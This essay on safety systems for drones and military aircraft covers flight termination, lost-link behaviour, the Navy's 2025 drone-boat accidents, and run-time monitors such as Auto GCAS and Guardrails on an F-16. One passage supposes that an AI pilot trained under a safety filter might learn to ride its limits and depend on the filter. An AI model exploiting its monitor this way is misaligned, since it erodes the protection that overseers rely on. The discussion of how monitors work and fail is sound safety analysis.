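American test ranges have long required a flight termination system on missiles, and on unmanned aircraft that might leave the range. A safety officer on the ground tracks the aircraft and sends a command if it heads somewhere it could kill people. The system then ends the flight, perhaps by splitting a fuel tank with explosive, shutting off the engine or moving the control surfaces so that the aircraft dives. It has its own receiver and battery, because the fault that sent the aircraft off course may also have disabled the autopilot or the main power supply.

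The requirements are in RCC 319, a standard from the Range Commanders Council, through which the American ranges agree on common rules. It sets a reliability goal of at least 0.999 at 95% confidence. Proving this by trial alone would take about 3,000 trials without a failure, as it would for an inhibit that may fail once in 1,000 demands, and each complete trial would destroy an aircraft. The standard therefore relies mainly on design rules and tests of individual components. Designers have to duplicate critical parts, keep the system independent of the rest of the aircraft, and make sure no single fault can disable it.

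Adding a second cutoff chain makes the system more likely to end a flight when it should, but also more likely to end one by mistake. This is the always/never problem of nuclear weapons applied to a device meant to destroy the vehicle carrying it. Suppose one chain of receiver, battery and cutoff device works 97% of the time. With two independent chains, either of which can end the flight, both fail 0.03 × 0.03, or 0.09%, of the time, which just meets the goal. But if each chain also ends a flight by mistake once in 10,000 flights, two chains do so about twice in 10,000. Designers could prevent most of these mistakes by requiring both chains to agree, but then the system would work only 0.97 × 0.97, or about 94%, of the time.

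The command usually has two steps, "arm" and "terminate". In older systems, each step is a particular combination of audio tones on a set radio frequency, which noise is very unlikely to reproduce. The tones do not identify the sender, however, so a correct command sent from the wrong place also works.

Designers can also set the system to end the flight when the range's signal disappears. This stops a runaway aircraft that has left the transmitter's reach. In war, however, an enemy with a jammer could use this rule to bring down aircraft without firing at them. Even without an enemy, if a fleet flew 1,000 missions a year and lost its link on 1% of them, the rule would destroy ten aircraft a year, including those that would have regained contact a minute later.

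### A termination signal from another base

On 29 March 1999 a Global Hawk, a large unarmed reconnaissance aircraft, was on a test flight from Edwards Air Force Base in California, flying over the China Lake range at about 41,000 feet. Engineers at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada were checking the termination signal they would need for Global Hawk flights planned there for the following month. They did not know that a Global Hawk was already flying within reach of their transmitter.

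China Lake is about 250 kilometres from Nellis, but the radio horizon from 41,000 feet is more than 400 kilometres away, so the Global Hawk received the test signal. It began its programmed termination manoeuvre, a rolling vertical descent into the ground. The programme lost one of its first two aircraft and its only complete set of sensors. The Air Force attributed the loss to poor coordination of radio frequencies between the two bases.

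The procedure for sharing frequencies failed. The aircraft was working properly, its operators had contact with it, and the termination system worked as designed. A second receiver would not have helped, because it would have picked up the same signal. The termination system's independence is normally its main strength, but here it meant that the working autopilot could not prevent the dive.

A kill command is itself a point of failure because anyone who can send it can destroy a working machine, whether by mistake, through a badly planned test, or deliberately, in the case of an enemy who has copied the signal. Newer termination systems use coded digital messages that can single out one aircraft, which would block a signal meant for a different one. However, technicians have the added maintenance task of loading matching codes on the ground and in the aircraft. If they load the wrong code,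 the aircraft will not respond to a command that could save lives.

Designers could instead let the system act only if the aircraft has left its permitted area. That would have saved the Global Hawk, but the check needs a reliable position. If an aircraft strays because its navigation has failed, it might calculate that it is still inside the area and block the command.

### Sending it home

When a valuable aircraft loses its link over friendly territory, returning it is usually better than destroying it. The aircraft typically climbs, which may restore the link if hills were blocking it, and then follows a stored route to a point near its base. It circles there while the operators try to reconnect. If they fail, it lands itself if possible, or flies to a place where it can crash without hurting anyone.

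Flying home requires much more of the aircraft than terminating the flight, because the engine, navigation, flight controls and software all have to keep working. Someone also has to keep the stored route up to date. If a crew moves the aircraft to a new patrol area on the far side of a mountain and leaves the old route in the computer, the aircraft may hit the mountain on its way home. Nobody will notice the mistake while the link works, just as nobody notices a stuck inhibit until a bad command arrives.

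On 2 August 2010, operators at a Navy airfield in southern Maryland lost contact with an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, a little over an hour into a test flight. It should have returned to the airfield, but it flew about 23 miles towards Washington, entered the city's restricted airspace and came within about 40 miles of the city, as The New York Times reported later that month. After about half an hour, operators regained control through another ground station and brought it back undamaged. The Navy blamed a software problem that had kept the helicopter from following its lost-link instructions.

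The control link had failed, and then so had the return program that was supposed to make losing the link harmless. The operators regained control through a second ground station, which could take over the same aircraft without relying on the faulty program. This would not have worked if the helicopter's own radio had broken.

On 13 September 2009, the crew of an Air Force MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, lost control of it during a combat mission over Afghanistan. The drone continued on a course that would have taken it across the country's northern border. An F-15E fighter shot it down over a remote area before it got there. The drone's crew reportedly regained contact as it came down and steered it into a mountain.

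Here too the link failed, and whatever return procedure the Reaper had did not turn it round in time. The Air Force did not explain why in its announcement. A crewed fighter then served as an improvised termination system. It was as independent of the drone as a backup can be, but it worked only because it was near enough and its pilot could find the drone and had permission to shoot. If the drone's crew did regain contact on the way down, waiting might have saved the aircraft. But commanders could not have known that beforehand, and if they had waited, the armed drone could have flown into another country.

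### Stopping: the Navy's drone boats

Unlike an aeroplane, a boat that loses its control link can stop and float. The US Navy tested this response off California in 2025, sometimes unintentionally. The trials were part of Replicator, a Pentagon programme to acquire thousands of air and sea drones by August of that year.

The best-known boat in the trials was the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft, or GARC, a seatless 16-foot speedboat built by BlackSea Technologies. BlackSea's rival Saronic made the Corsair. Other companies could supply the software that steered the boats, and two defence companies, L3Harris and Anduril, had each written autonomy software for the GARC. Commands often travelled over Starlink, SpaceX's commercial satellite network, so a single order could pass through the products of three companies.

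The U.S. Navy was buying small boats before these trials were over. According to its fact file, the Navy awarded a large production contract in May 2025 to equip the fleet quickly, and was using the boats it received for experiments.

*Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon's growing reliance on SpaceX* (Jeans, 2026) describes a Navy safety report on tests of boats and flying drones in April 2025. Starlink's connection was unreliable because controlling several vehicles at once used so much data. The report also described problems with Silvus radios and a Viasat network system, so switching to other equipment was not an obvious remedy.

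#### May: boats that would not take commands

In May, boats running Anduril's Lattice software rejected their inputs during a Navy exercise and idled. The Wall Street Journal reported the failure that November. According to OECD's *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, the stopped boats endangered other vessels, and Navy documents contained warnings that people could die if the problems weren't corrected. The entry consists of machine-written summaries of press articles, and only one summary includes collisions, so they are too poorly supported to count as part of the May failure.

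In Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, Anduril confirms a very similar event, in which several unmanned boats had to be towed to shore because of a software fault. Engineers fixed the fault before testing resumed. The account gives no date, but Anduril was responding to the November coverage and was probably describing the same exercise. The company argued that large trials bring together systems built on different assumptions and are the right place for such faults to appear. It complained that journalists had picked out a handful of setbacks from thousands of tests a year, but admitted that "we do fail … a lot".

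The company is right that a trial should expose faults, and its quick repair counts in its favour. But its reply does not address the Navy's reported concern for the safety of people on nearby vessels while the boats idled. Idling was supposed to be the fail-safe state, but the boats were also rejecting commands, so operators could not move them out of the way.

#### 23 June: the boat under tow

The next accident was nearly the reverse, because a drone boat acted on a command that nobody had meant to send. On 23 June, support boats were towing drone boats out to sea from the Channel Islands Harbor marina when one drone boat accelerated past a support boat and capsized it. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quoted a Naval Information Warfare Systems Command statement about a week later, which said a preliminary investigation had found that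 the drone boat "received an inadvertent command that turned the engine on". Rescuers recovered the support boat's operator, who declined medical attention, and the Navy halted the activity for a safety stand-down.

Neither the command's spokesperson nor BlackSea answered when DefenseScoop asked whether a person or a technical fault had sent the instruction. The spokesperson also declined to confirm that the boat was a GARC. In August 2025 Reuters identified the boat as one of BlackSea's, citing four people familiar with the matter.

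Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026), a history of the American military's adoption of AI, gives the fullest account. The drone boats' engines were in neutral and their autonomy mode was off, because operators were not supposed to turn it on until the boats were well out to sea. A GARC running L3Harris software lurched forward after an operator on the dock accidentally sent it a message that released the safety lock on its autonomy mode.

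In that mode, the software was designed to prevent collisions by keeping the boat at least 80 metres from every other object, and this rule probably helped to cause the accident. The boat was still tied to the towboat, almost certainly by a rope much shorter than 80 metres, so it could not get far enough away. It sped up, slowed down and swung from side to side across the towboat's bow until the towboat capsized and threw its captain into the water.

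The drone then turned back and advanced quickly towards the overturned boat, for reasons that remain unclear. The captain of another towboat put his own vessel between the drone and the man in the water, and a third boat picked him up. All of this took three minutes.

Manson attributes the accident to the operator's slip, but releasing a lock should not by itself start a boat. Either the same message also switched autonomy on, or the software was already set to run and only the lock was stopping it. One person with direct knowledge told Reuters that human error and software failures had both contributed, and that the software failures included a breakdown in communication between the boat's systems and the autonomy software. That would explain why the boat started, but the account comes from a single unnamed source.

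L3Harris told Manson that the operator did not work for the company and that its software had proved able to control a mix of unmanned craft from different manufacturers. Neither point explains why one mistaken message could set a towed boat in motion.

The captain of the towboat was the person in most danger but had no way to stop the drone, even though its engine was only a few metres away. The Global Hawk had crashed for the opposite reason, because people who had no part in its flight were able to end it. A kill command sent from the dock might have stopped the drone, but it would have used the same kind of remote control that had just failed. A pull cord on the drone's stern, wired straight to its ignition, would have been more independent of that control.

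Engineers afterwards fitted the boats with a physical button to block accidental commands and made each boat display its operating mode prominently. The rival companies also agreed to share safety lessons. The button resembles a lock in a fuze, because a radio message cannot operate it. But someone has to be beside the boat to use it, and if the crew forget to release it before casting off, the boat will not respond.

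#### July: the stalled boat

In July, during a test meant to show off the Pentagon's best drone boats, one of them stalled. While officials tried to fix what Reuters calls a software glitch, a second boat hit the stalled boat's starboard side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water.

Reuters obtained videos of the collision, and two sources verified them. The name GARC-096 is visible on one boat. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) identifies the drifting boat by its appearance as a Saronic Corsair and the moving one as a GARC, which hit a wave just before the impact and seemed to continue on its course. The same article attributes June's mistaken command to a "human participant", although the Navy's statement had not settled that point.

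The collision is well documented, but public accounts do not establish whose software was steering the moving boat or why it did not avoid an obstacle in plain view. The person who described software failures and human error in the June accident told Reuters that the same combination also caused this collision. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment.

After the collision, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that had acquired technology for the tests, indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million, according to two people familiar with the matter. The timing suggests a connection but does not prove that L3Harris software caused the collision. L3Harris declined to discuss the contract, and Toby Magsig, who oversees its autonomous software, said the company "stands behind the safety, integrity and capability" of the product. The Pentagon did not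 answer questions about the causes, but a spokesperson described the tests as part of a "competitive and iterative approach".

#### August: two dozen at once

In August, a worldwide Starlink outage cut off about two dozen unmanned boats during another test, and they drifted off the California coast for almost an hour. Jeans bases this account on internal Navy documents and one person familiar with the matter. Starlink connections had also been intermittent during other Navy tests in the preceding weeks, and the cause was not immediately clear.

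The Navy and SpaceX did not respond to his requests for comment, and the Pentagon did not answer questions about the test. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said the department uses "multiple, robust, resilient systems for its broad network". Even if that is true of the Pentagon as a whole, the boats could not switch to another system during the outage.

Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Jeans that the Navy should accept the risk because Starlink is so widely available. His argument is reasonable if the boats can cope for an hour without it. Starlink's cheap, nearly worldwide coverage may well prevent more lost links than its outages cause. But in an outage the boats lose their links all at once, which is much worse for a fleet than losing a few at a time.

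The evidence for the four main failures varies in quality:

| 2025 | Event | On the record or on video | From unnamed people, internal documents or later accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Boats reject inputs and idle | Anduril describes several boats towed in after a software fault, without a date | Danger to other vessels; Navy warnings of possible loss of life |
| 23 June | Towed boat capsizes its support boat | Navy statement on an inadvertent command; L3Harris statement that the operator was not its employee | The released safety lock, the 80-metre rule and contributing software failures |
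| July | Moving boat hits a stalled one | Video of the collision | The software glitch in the stalled boat; the cause of the collision; the paused contract |
| August | About two dozen boats adrift | The outage, which affected millions of Starlink users | The effect on the boats and the length of the interruption |

### When idling is safe

Idling is an excellent fail-safe for a boat in an empty sea. A one-knot current carries it less than two kilometres in an hour, and an unarmed 16-foot boat does little harm as it drifts. Its operators can restore the link or send someone to fetch it. If the fault turns out to be trivial, they have not lost the boat, as they would have lost an aircraft by terminating its flight.

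In traffic, a machine that enters its safe state becomes an obstacle to others. If every boat in a group stops together, as most of them may have done in August, the gaps between them change only slowly. If one boat stops and the rest carry on, the boat behind can run into it. At 22 knots, a boat 80 metres behind has about seven seconds to turn or slow down. A stalled boat could radio a warning, unless the fault has also disabled its radio. A bright light with its own battery would be a simple backup, provided the boats behind have cameras and software that can recognise it. In a harbour or shipping lane, the vessels that have to avoid the stalled boat may have people on board.

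A boat that idles under fire is an easy target. A gunner has to aim ahead of a boat crossing at 22 knots, which moves 11 metres every second, but can aim straight at a stationary one. The enemy can also tow an idling boat away and examine it. If jamming makes the boats idle, the enemy can choose when they stop. Idling is a particular problem for an escort boat, because the ship it protects must either wait or leave it behind.

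A staged response would avoid some of these dangers. A boat that lost its link could slow down, follow a stored heading out of the traffic lane, and idle only once it was clear, while a separate circuit cut power to any weapon. But this requires working steering and sensors, and the boats in May had stopped because of a fault in how they handled commands. A simple second controller, able only to hold a heading at low speed, might have moved them out of the way, but it would also have been another program that could start an engine while the boat was under tow.

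Operators therefore need to choose a lost-link response that suits the boat's location, and change it as the boat moves. A boat leaving harbour might be set at first to cut its engine if it loses the link, later to clear the lane, and in open water to return to its ship. Someone can forget each change or get it wrong, as with an aircraft's stored return route or the mode of the boat in the marina.

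### The boats in 2026

At the time of the June accident, according to Manson, Replicator's creators were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an unmanned boat. The programme delivered hundreds of drones by its August deadline instead of the thousands it had planned.

About a year later, in July 2026, American forces used three Saronic Corsairs to strike a submarine and ship maintenance facility at Iran's Bandar Abbas naval base. Defense News' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026) quotes a description of the attack as the first American use of sea drones in combat. On 17 July a GARC took part in its first live-fire exercise, the sinking of the retired assault ship USS *Peleliu* off Hawaii. Its operators can drive it by hand, control it as part of a swarm or give it a target to follow by radar. Sarah Weinstein, who commands the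 Navy division responsible, said her sailors had extended its uses from a limited set of tasks to escort and surveillance.

These new jobs make a bad response to a lost link more dangerous. A GARC can carry up to 1,000 pounds, and if that load includes a weapon, a repeat of the June accident could threaten everyone in the marina. The button and the mode display address that accident, but they don't help when a boat stalls in front of another or loses its satellite connection at sea. The Navy has not announced a comparable fix for either problem.

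Anduril has also tested its Lattice software on a much larger vessel. The Maritime Executive's *HD Hyundai and Anduril Demonstrate Autonomous Vessel for US Navy* reports a trial of about three and a half hours near Long Beach, California, in which Lattice worked with navigation software from the South Korean shipbuilder HD Hyundai on a 368-ton support vessel. The companies say the trial included emergency responses to system failures and that control stations on shore monitored the vessel throughout. A small boat could not easily tow a ship of that size away if it idled in a traffic lane.

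## An F-16 with software that overrides unsafe commands

A lost-link procedure starts only when messages stop arriving, so it cannot stop a controller that is in full contact with its operators from flying a working aircraft into a hill. Engineers guard against that danger with run-time assurance, in which a simple monitor can override a complex controller. American F-16s have carried such a system since 2014, and in 2024 a modified F-16 tested a newer one that can hold the jet at the edge of several limits at once.

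### Two controllers and a switch

Most such systems descend from the Simplex architecture, which *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) credits to the computer scientist Lui Sha, one of the paper's co-authors. Simplex pairs a capable controller that nobody has proved safe with a simple one that engineers have checked thoroughly. The capable controller normally flies the aircraft, and a switch hands control to the simple one when it approaches an unsafe state.

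The simple controller might only level the wings and climb, since it doesn't have to do the mission. This keeps it short enough to check and makes a shared mistake less likely than in the launch interceptor experiment, where all 27 programs solved the same problem.

The switch has to act while the simple controller can still save the aircraft. Suppose a jet is descending at 150 metres a second, and the simple controller can slow the descent by 30 metres a second every second. Stopping the descent takes five seconds, and the jet loses 375 metres of height in that time. If the switch waits until the jet is 300 metres above the ground, the jet will crash even if the simple controller works correctly. If the switch always acts at 1,000 metres, it will interrupt many dives that the pilot would have ended safely. A better switch keeps calculating the path the jet would follow if the simple controller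 took over, and acts when that path is about to reach the ground.

The switch and the simple controller also have to keep working when the main controller fails. Ancel (2024) describes NASA tests on small drones in which the assurance system ran independently of the unproven autopilot. The drones met several hazards in each flight, sometimes at the same time. The system handled them automatically or through a pilot, and the drones then continued their flights.

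### The automatic ground collision avoidance system

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, has the Simplex structure, with a human pilot in place of the unproven controller. Pilots fly working jets into the ground because they black out in a hard turn, lose track of which way is up, or concentrate too long on a target. Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with the Air Force and NASA, says on its *Auto GCAS* page that such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

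The system predicts the jet's path and compares it with a stored map of ground heights. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity. One manoeuvre is enough for a fighter, which has the thrust to climb steeply. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, the documentation for an open-source version, explains that slower aircraft need at least three manoeuvres: a straight climb, a climbing left turn and a climbing right turn, so their monitor must also choose which one to use.

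The same documentation ranks the system's requirements:

1. Do no harm. If the system cannot verify the data from its orientation sensors, for example, it switches itself off, because a pull "up" in an inverted jet is a pull towards the ground.
2. Do not interfere with the pilot unless a collision is imminent.
3. Avoid the ground.

The system gives avoiding the ground the lowest priority because pilots who experience frequent false recoveries tend to switch it off. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* (Swihart, Barfield and colleagues, 2011) likewise ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft. The designers accept that the system will fail to prevent some crashes so that pilots will leave it on.

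This ranking makes sense only with a competent pilot on board. When Auto GCAS switches itself off because of doubtful sensor data, the pilot can usually still look out of the window. An unproven AI pilot might be relying on the same doubtful data, so switching the monitor off would remove the protection just when the AI was most likely to make a mistake. Designers of an uncrewed jet would therefore need another way to handle bad data.

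### Twelve aircraft and thirteen pilots

Development tests ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. If the tests resembled real emergencies, the rule of thumb for failure-free trials puts the failure rate below about one in 560 with 95% confidence.

By the latest count, the system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* attributes this figure to the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli subsidiary, who announced that Israel would fit the system to its own F-16s. Lockheed Martin's page gives the same numbers. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from AFRL, the Air Force laboratory that helped develop the system, gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft and is probably older.

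In one of these cases, a student pilot with the Arizona Air National Guard lost consciousness during a high-speed manoeuvre. The system rolled his jet upright and began to pull up, and he regained consciousness in time to pull harder himself.

Whether the software saved a pilot is partly a matter of judgement, because nobody can know what the pilot would have done a second later. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three incidents involving the F-22, which has a different version of the system. The Air Force Safety Center credited the software with all three saves, but Lockheed Martin was sure of only one. Crash records are less open to dispute, and the FAA VAIL Project reports that the F-16 had had no crash of this kind in the more than eight years since the system was installed.

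Not all F-16s have Auto GCAS. It needs digital flight controls, and Taiwan's older jets have analogue ones, so Lockheed Martin had to develop a partly digital replacement. In December 2025 a Taiwanese pilot blacked out and his F-16V fell from 20,000 to 6,000 feet before repeated radio calls from another pilot woke him. A month later, another F-16V crashed into the sea. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) reports that Taiwan's defence minister expected the first installations by the end of 2026 and the last by the end of 2027.

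In the same article, Huang Yang-te, a former F-16 instructor, warned against blaming the January crash on the jet's lack of Auto GCAS. The system takes data from the jet's mission computer, so it could not have acted if that computer had failed. As a backup, Auto GCAS is independent of the pilot, who causes most of the crashes it is meant to prevent, but it still depends on the jet's electronics.

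The designers also had to decide whether the pilot could override the system. Pilots wanted the final say, and an early test team gave it to them. NLR's *Increasing implementation of Auto Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto-GCAS on civilian airliners)* recounts that the team changed its mind after testing, because even a slight push in the wrong direction could take the jet below its minimum altitude. Some recoveries lost hundreds of extra feet. The version in service still has an override, so a disoriented pilot can defeat the system, but a pilot can also stop a recovery the software started by mistake.

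### The control barrier rule

Auto GCAS acts only at the last moment and then takes over completely. A control barrier function works more gradually, by restricting how fast an aircraft may approach a limit. It is named after the mathematical function that measures the remaining margin.

Take a jet that must stay above 1,000 metres. Call its margin *h*:

*h* = altitude − 1,000 metres

The jet is safe as long as *h* is zero or more. One could simply forbid it to descend once *h* reaches zero, but a jet in a steep dive cannot stop there. The rule therefore ties the permitted rate of descent to the margin that remains:

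rate of change of *h* ≥ −α*h*

When the jet descends, the rate of change of *h* is negative, so the rule limits the descent rate to α times *h*. The designer chooses α, and a larger value lets the jet approach the floor faster. With α at 0.5 per second, a jet 200 metres above the floor may descend at up to 0.5 × 200, or 100 metres a second.

| Altitude | Margin *h* | Fastest permitted descent | What happens to a command to descend at 150 m/s |
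|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 m | 400 m | 200 m/s | No change |
| 1,300 m | 300 m | 150 m/s | No change |
| 1,200 m | 200 m | 100 m/s | The filter cuts it to 100 m/s |
| 1,040 m | 40 m | 20 m/s | The filter cuts it to 20 m/s |
| 1,000 m | 0 | 0 | The jet flies level |

To see why the jet never goes through the floor, consider the fastest approach that the rule permits, in which the rate of change of *h* equals −α*h* at every moment. The margin then shrinks by the same proportion in each second, so that after *t* seconds

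*h* = *h*₀e^(−α*t*)

where *h*₀ is the margin at the start. With α at 0.5, about 61% of the margin remains after each second. A positive number that keeps shrinking by a fixed proportion gets ever closer to zero but never reaches it. Any slower descent leaves a larger margin. If a gust pushes the jet below the floor, *h* becomes negative and the same rule demands a climb. At 990 metres, the jet would have to climb at 5 metres a second or more.

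This arithmetic assumes that the jet can change its rate of descent as quickly as the rule requires. A jet descending at 150 metres a second that starts to follow the rule at 1,300 metres would at first have to slow its descent by 75 metres a second every second, which is more than 7 g on top of the 1 g that a pilot feels in level flight. With α at 0.2, the extra load falls to about 3 g, but the filter starts to cut the descent at 1,750 metres instead of 1,300.

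The Simplex switch described earlier, with the same 3 g of extra pull, would not have needed to act until 1,375 metres. In this simplified case, a filter that follows the barrier rule always starts to act twice as high above the floor as a last-moment switch with the same maximum pull. But the filter reduces the pilot's command gradually and leaves the rest of it unchanged.

### How Guardrails works

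Guardrails is a run-time assurance system based on control barrier theory. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe its tests on VISTA, an F-16 that Lockheed Martin modified to test new flight software. They believe these were the first flights of a barrier-based controller on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft. Singletary is the chief executive of 3Laws, which develops such systems for sale.

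A typical barrier filter searches for the safe command closest to the one the pilot requested. To find it, the filter has to calculate how the margin would respond to small changes in every part of the aircraft's motion, which takes a lot of computation for a jet. Guardrails avoids this calculation by blending the pilot's command with the command for a backup manoeuvre.

The backup is a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, in whichever direction is shorter. It takes the jet away from a geofence, an invisible boundary that the jet must not cross. At 200 metres a second and a bank of 60 degrees, the turn's radius is about 2.4 kilometres, so a jet flying straight at the geofence has to start turning well before it gets there.

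Guardrails therefore predicts the path the jet would follow if the backup turn began immediately, and uses the smallest margin anywhere on that path instead of the jet's present distance to the limit. If the jet in the example is 3 kilometres from the fence, it has only about 600 metres to spare, because the turn would use up the rest. When several limits apply, Guardrails uses the one with the smallest margin.

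The blending formula is

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

λ is close to zero when the predicted margin is large, and rises smoothly to one as the margin falls to zero. Suppose the pilot commands 0.5 g, which would steepen a descent, and the backup commands 1.5 g. If λ is one half, the jet receives a 1 g command. When the pilot turns away from the limit, λ falls again and the pilot regains full control.

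The g limits work more simply, because Guardrails just cuts off any request above or below them.

### Fourteen tests in five flights

The team flew with the US Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base in California between 9 and 20 September 2024. They completed 14 test points, or planned trials, in five flights. Guardrails supervised a human pilot in every trial, and in many the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits.

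| Limits in force | What the pilot did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0.2 and 4 g | Pulled hard, asking for far more than 4 g | The command stayed within the limits, but the measured load briefly exceeded them by fractions of a g |
| Floor of 18,700 feet, ceiling of 22,700 feet | Tried to climb through the ceiling, then to descend through the floor | The jet stayed between them, with some bobbing near the limits |
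| Geofence | Flew straight at the fence, then tried for about 25 seconds to roll towards it | The jet turned parallel to the fence and stayed outside the forbidden area |
| Geofence and floor | Flew at the fence with the nose about five degrees down | The jet banked to about 60 degrees and pulled up, and the pilot later took over to end the test |
| Geofence, altitude and g limits | Attacked the limits repeatedly, in one case over ten minutes | The fence and altitude limits held, with slight excesses of g |

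In one of the combined tests, the pilot turned hard towards the fence with the nose down and reached the floor at the same time. He needed to pull up sharply, and Guardrails let him do so but limited the command to 4 g. This result is useful because, in a crude set of separate inhibits, the g limit could have blocked the pull that the floor required. The test does not establish that Guardrails could resolve every such conflict. If only a 6 g pull can stop a dive, no command satisfies both limits, so the system has to keep the jet from entering that dive.

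Singletary and colleagues report a 100% success rate. That figure is fair if success means completing the test point, but the jet exceeded its g limit in several runs. Guardrails assumed that the jet responds to a command with a simple lag, but the real response was more complicated. A designer could compensate by setting the command limit slightly below the jet's true g limit.

The aircraft bobbed near the floor because the pilot pushed down while the backup pushed back. A stronger blend would have reduced the bobbing, but the team preferred to leave the pilot more control. Guardrails also began to act further above the floor than it needed to. Both problems come from how the system was tuned to balance enforcing the limit against leaving the pilot free to fly, and a wartime user might choose a different balance.

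The jet also lost speed rapidly during some tests, which was a potentially more serious problem. None of the limits covered speed, and the jet model Guardrails used for its predictions left out changes in airspeed. A jet that flies too slowly can stall, and then it cannot make the turn that the other limits depend on. The team proposes adding limits on the jet's pitch and on the angle at which its wings meet the air.

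The model also treats the jet as a single point, ignores wind, and assumes that the aircraft is intact, so damage could make its predictions wrong. Strictly, the guarantees apply only to the model. Singletary and colleagues cite work on drones and walking robots to argue that simple models can still protect complicated machines, and their own flights support this for one undamaged aircraft.

### AI pilots on the same jet

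AI programs have also flown VISTA, but in separate tests. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began having machine-learning programs fly the jet in December 2022. In September 2023 the programs flew it in practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots on board VISTA could take over, but DARPA said they did not need to during the dogfights. In May 2024 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in the jet while AI flew it.

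All of this happened before Guardrails flew on VISTA. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* describes the system in its introduction as supervising both human and AI pilots, but a human was at the controls in every VISTA test it reports.

There are reasons to expect the results to carry over. The blending formula does not depend on where a command comes from, and a test pilot who deliberately attacks the limits tests the system hard. However, the mathematical proof requires that a tiny change in the jet's position or motion not make the requested command jump. A learned policy that chooses from a fixed list of manoeuvres could break this condition, for example by switching from a left turn to a right turn as an opponent crosses the jet's nose.

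An AI pilot could also probe the limits for far longer than a human did in five flights. If it trains with Guardrails switched on, it may learn to fly at the floor and rely on the filter to keep the aircraft above it. If the filter then failed, the AI would not have learned to fly safely without it.

### Asking again before overriding

Another criticism of Simplex is that switching to the backup gives up the main controller's greater abilities. In *Perception Simplex*, an earlier design for self-driving cars, the safety program can respond to a missed obstacle only by bringing the car to a full stop. That is safe if the surrounding traffic can stop too, but the learned driving program might have steered around the obstacle if it had received data about it. On an armed aircraft, the equivalent would be abandoning an escort mission because of one bad turn.

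Bansal and colleagues propose a more cooperative design, also for cars. When the learned controller selects an unsafe action, the monitor sends back the limits that the action would break, and the controller selects another. If the new action passes the monitor's check, the car carries it out. Otherwise, the monitor applies its own safe action.

The car can carry out only the first proposal, the second proposal or the monitor's own action. The monitor checks any proposal before the car carries it out, and its own action is safe by design. The extra step therefore adds no new way for an unsafe action to get through, as long as the checks are correct and a safe action remains available.

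If the monitor on a jet requested a recalculated command, an aircraft descending at 150 metres a second would lose 75 metres during a half-second recalculation. To keep the backup available, the monitor would have to make the request half a second earlier, and it would then request recalculation of some commands that needed no correction.

The design also lets the learned software send information to the monitor. Safety standards normally forbid this, because a monitor that relies on unproven software can inherit its mistakes. Bansal and colleagues allow it under stated conditions. The simplest is that the information must not depend on the function being monitored. For example, a monitor that checks for missed obstacles may use the learned software's estimate of where the lane is, because lane estimation and obstacle detection do not use each other's results.

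But both can start from the same sensor data, so glare or dirt on that sensor could spoil both. Patriot had a similar weakness because it used a missing IFF reply in both the classification and the final check. Guardrails avoids this risk because it takes only commands from the pilot, not advice about where the limits are. It also avoids an all-or-nothing override, so the complaint about wasted capability applies much less to it than to a plain Simplex switch.

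### Limits that nobody can write as a number

All these systems enforce limits that a designer has written down. A jet could stay above its minimum altitude, outside its geofence and below 4 g while attacking a hospital.

In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) measured a milder form of this problem in a driving simulation. They gave a car faulty instructions that caused no immediate danger but spoiled its mission, such as skipping a required checkpoint, entering a restricted area or using up its fuel budget. Over 108 runs, a Simplex monitor that checked only for safe driving detected none of these faults. The car completed its mission 44% of the time, exactly as often as without a monitor.

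A monitor that also had the mission rules raised this to 73%. It rejected instructions that it predicted would prevent the car from reaching its checkpoints and goal within the budget. But it detected only 59% of the faults, even though Tsai and Hariri had chosen faults that matched its rules. Unforeseen kinds of fault would probably get through more often.

The restricted area in the simulation is much like VISTA's geofence. The simple monitor missed the area because nobody had given it the boundary. Some mission rules can therefore become ordinary limits once someone writes them down. For example, a commander could set a geofence around a known hospital and forbid the aircraft to release weapons inside it.

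Whether a target is lawful is much harder to express this way. Software can calculate an aircraft's margin above the floor by subtracting the floor from the measured altitude, but no sensor measures whether the people in a building are fighters, or whether the military value of an attack justifies the expected harm to civilians. Arkin's ethical governor, software that withholds permission to fire, is an attempt to turn such questions into conditions a program can check, but someone or something must still supply the facts.

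Even with perfect information, the barrier rule would not fit the question of whether an attack is lawful, because it relies on a margin that shrinks gradually. A jet passes through 1,200 metres on its way to 1,000, so the filter has time to slow it down. But a soldier who raises his hands becomes unlawful to attack at once. If a missile is already on its way, the backup manoeuvre would have to be one the missile can still perform.

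## Aircraft that keep flying after damage

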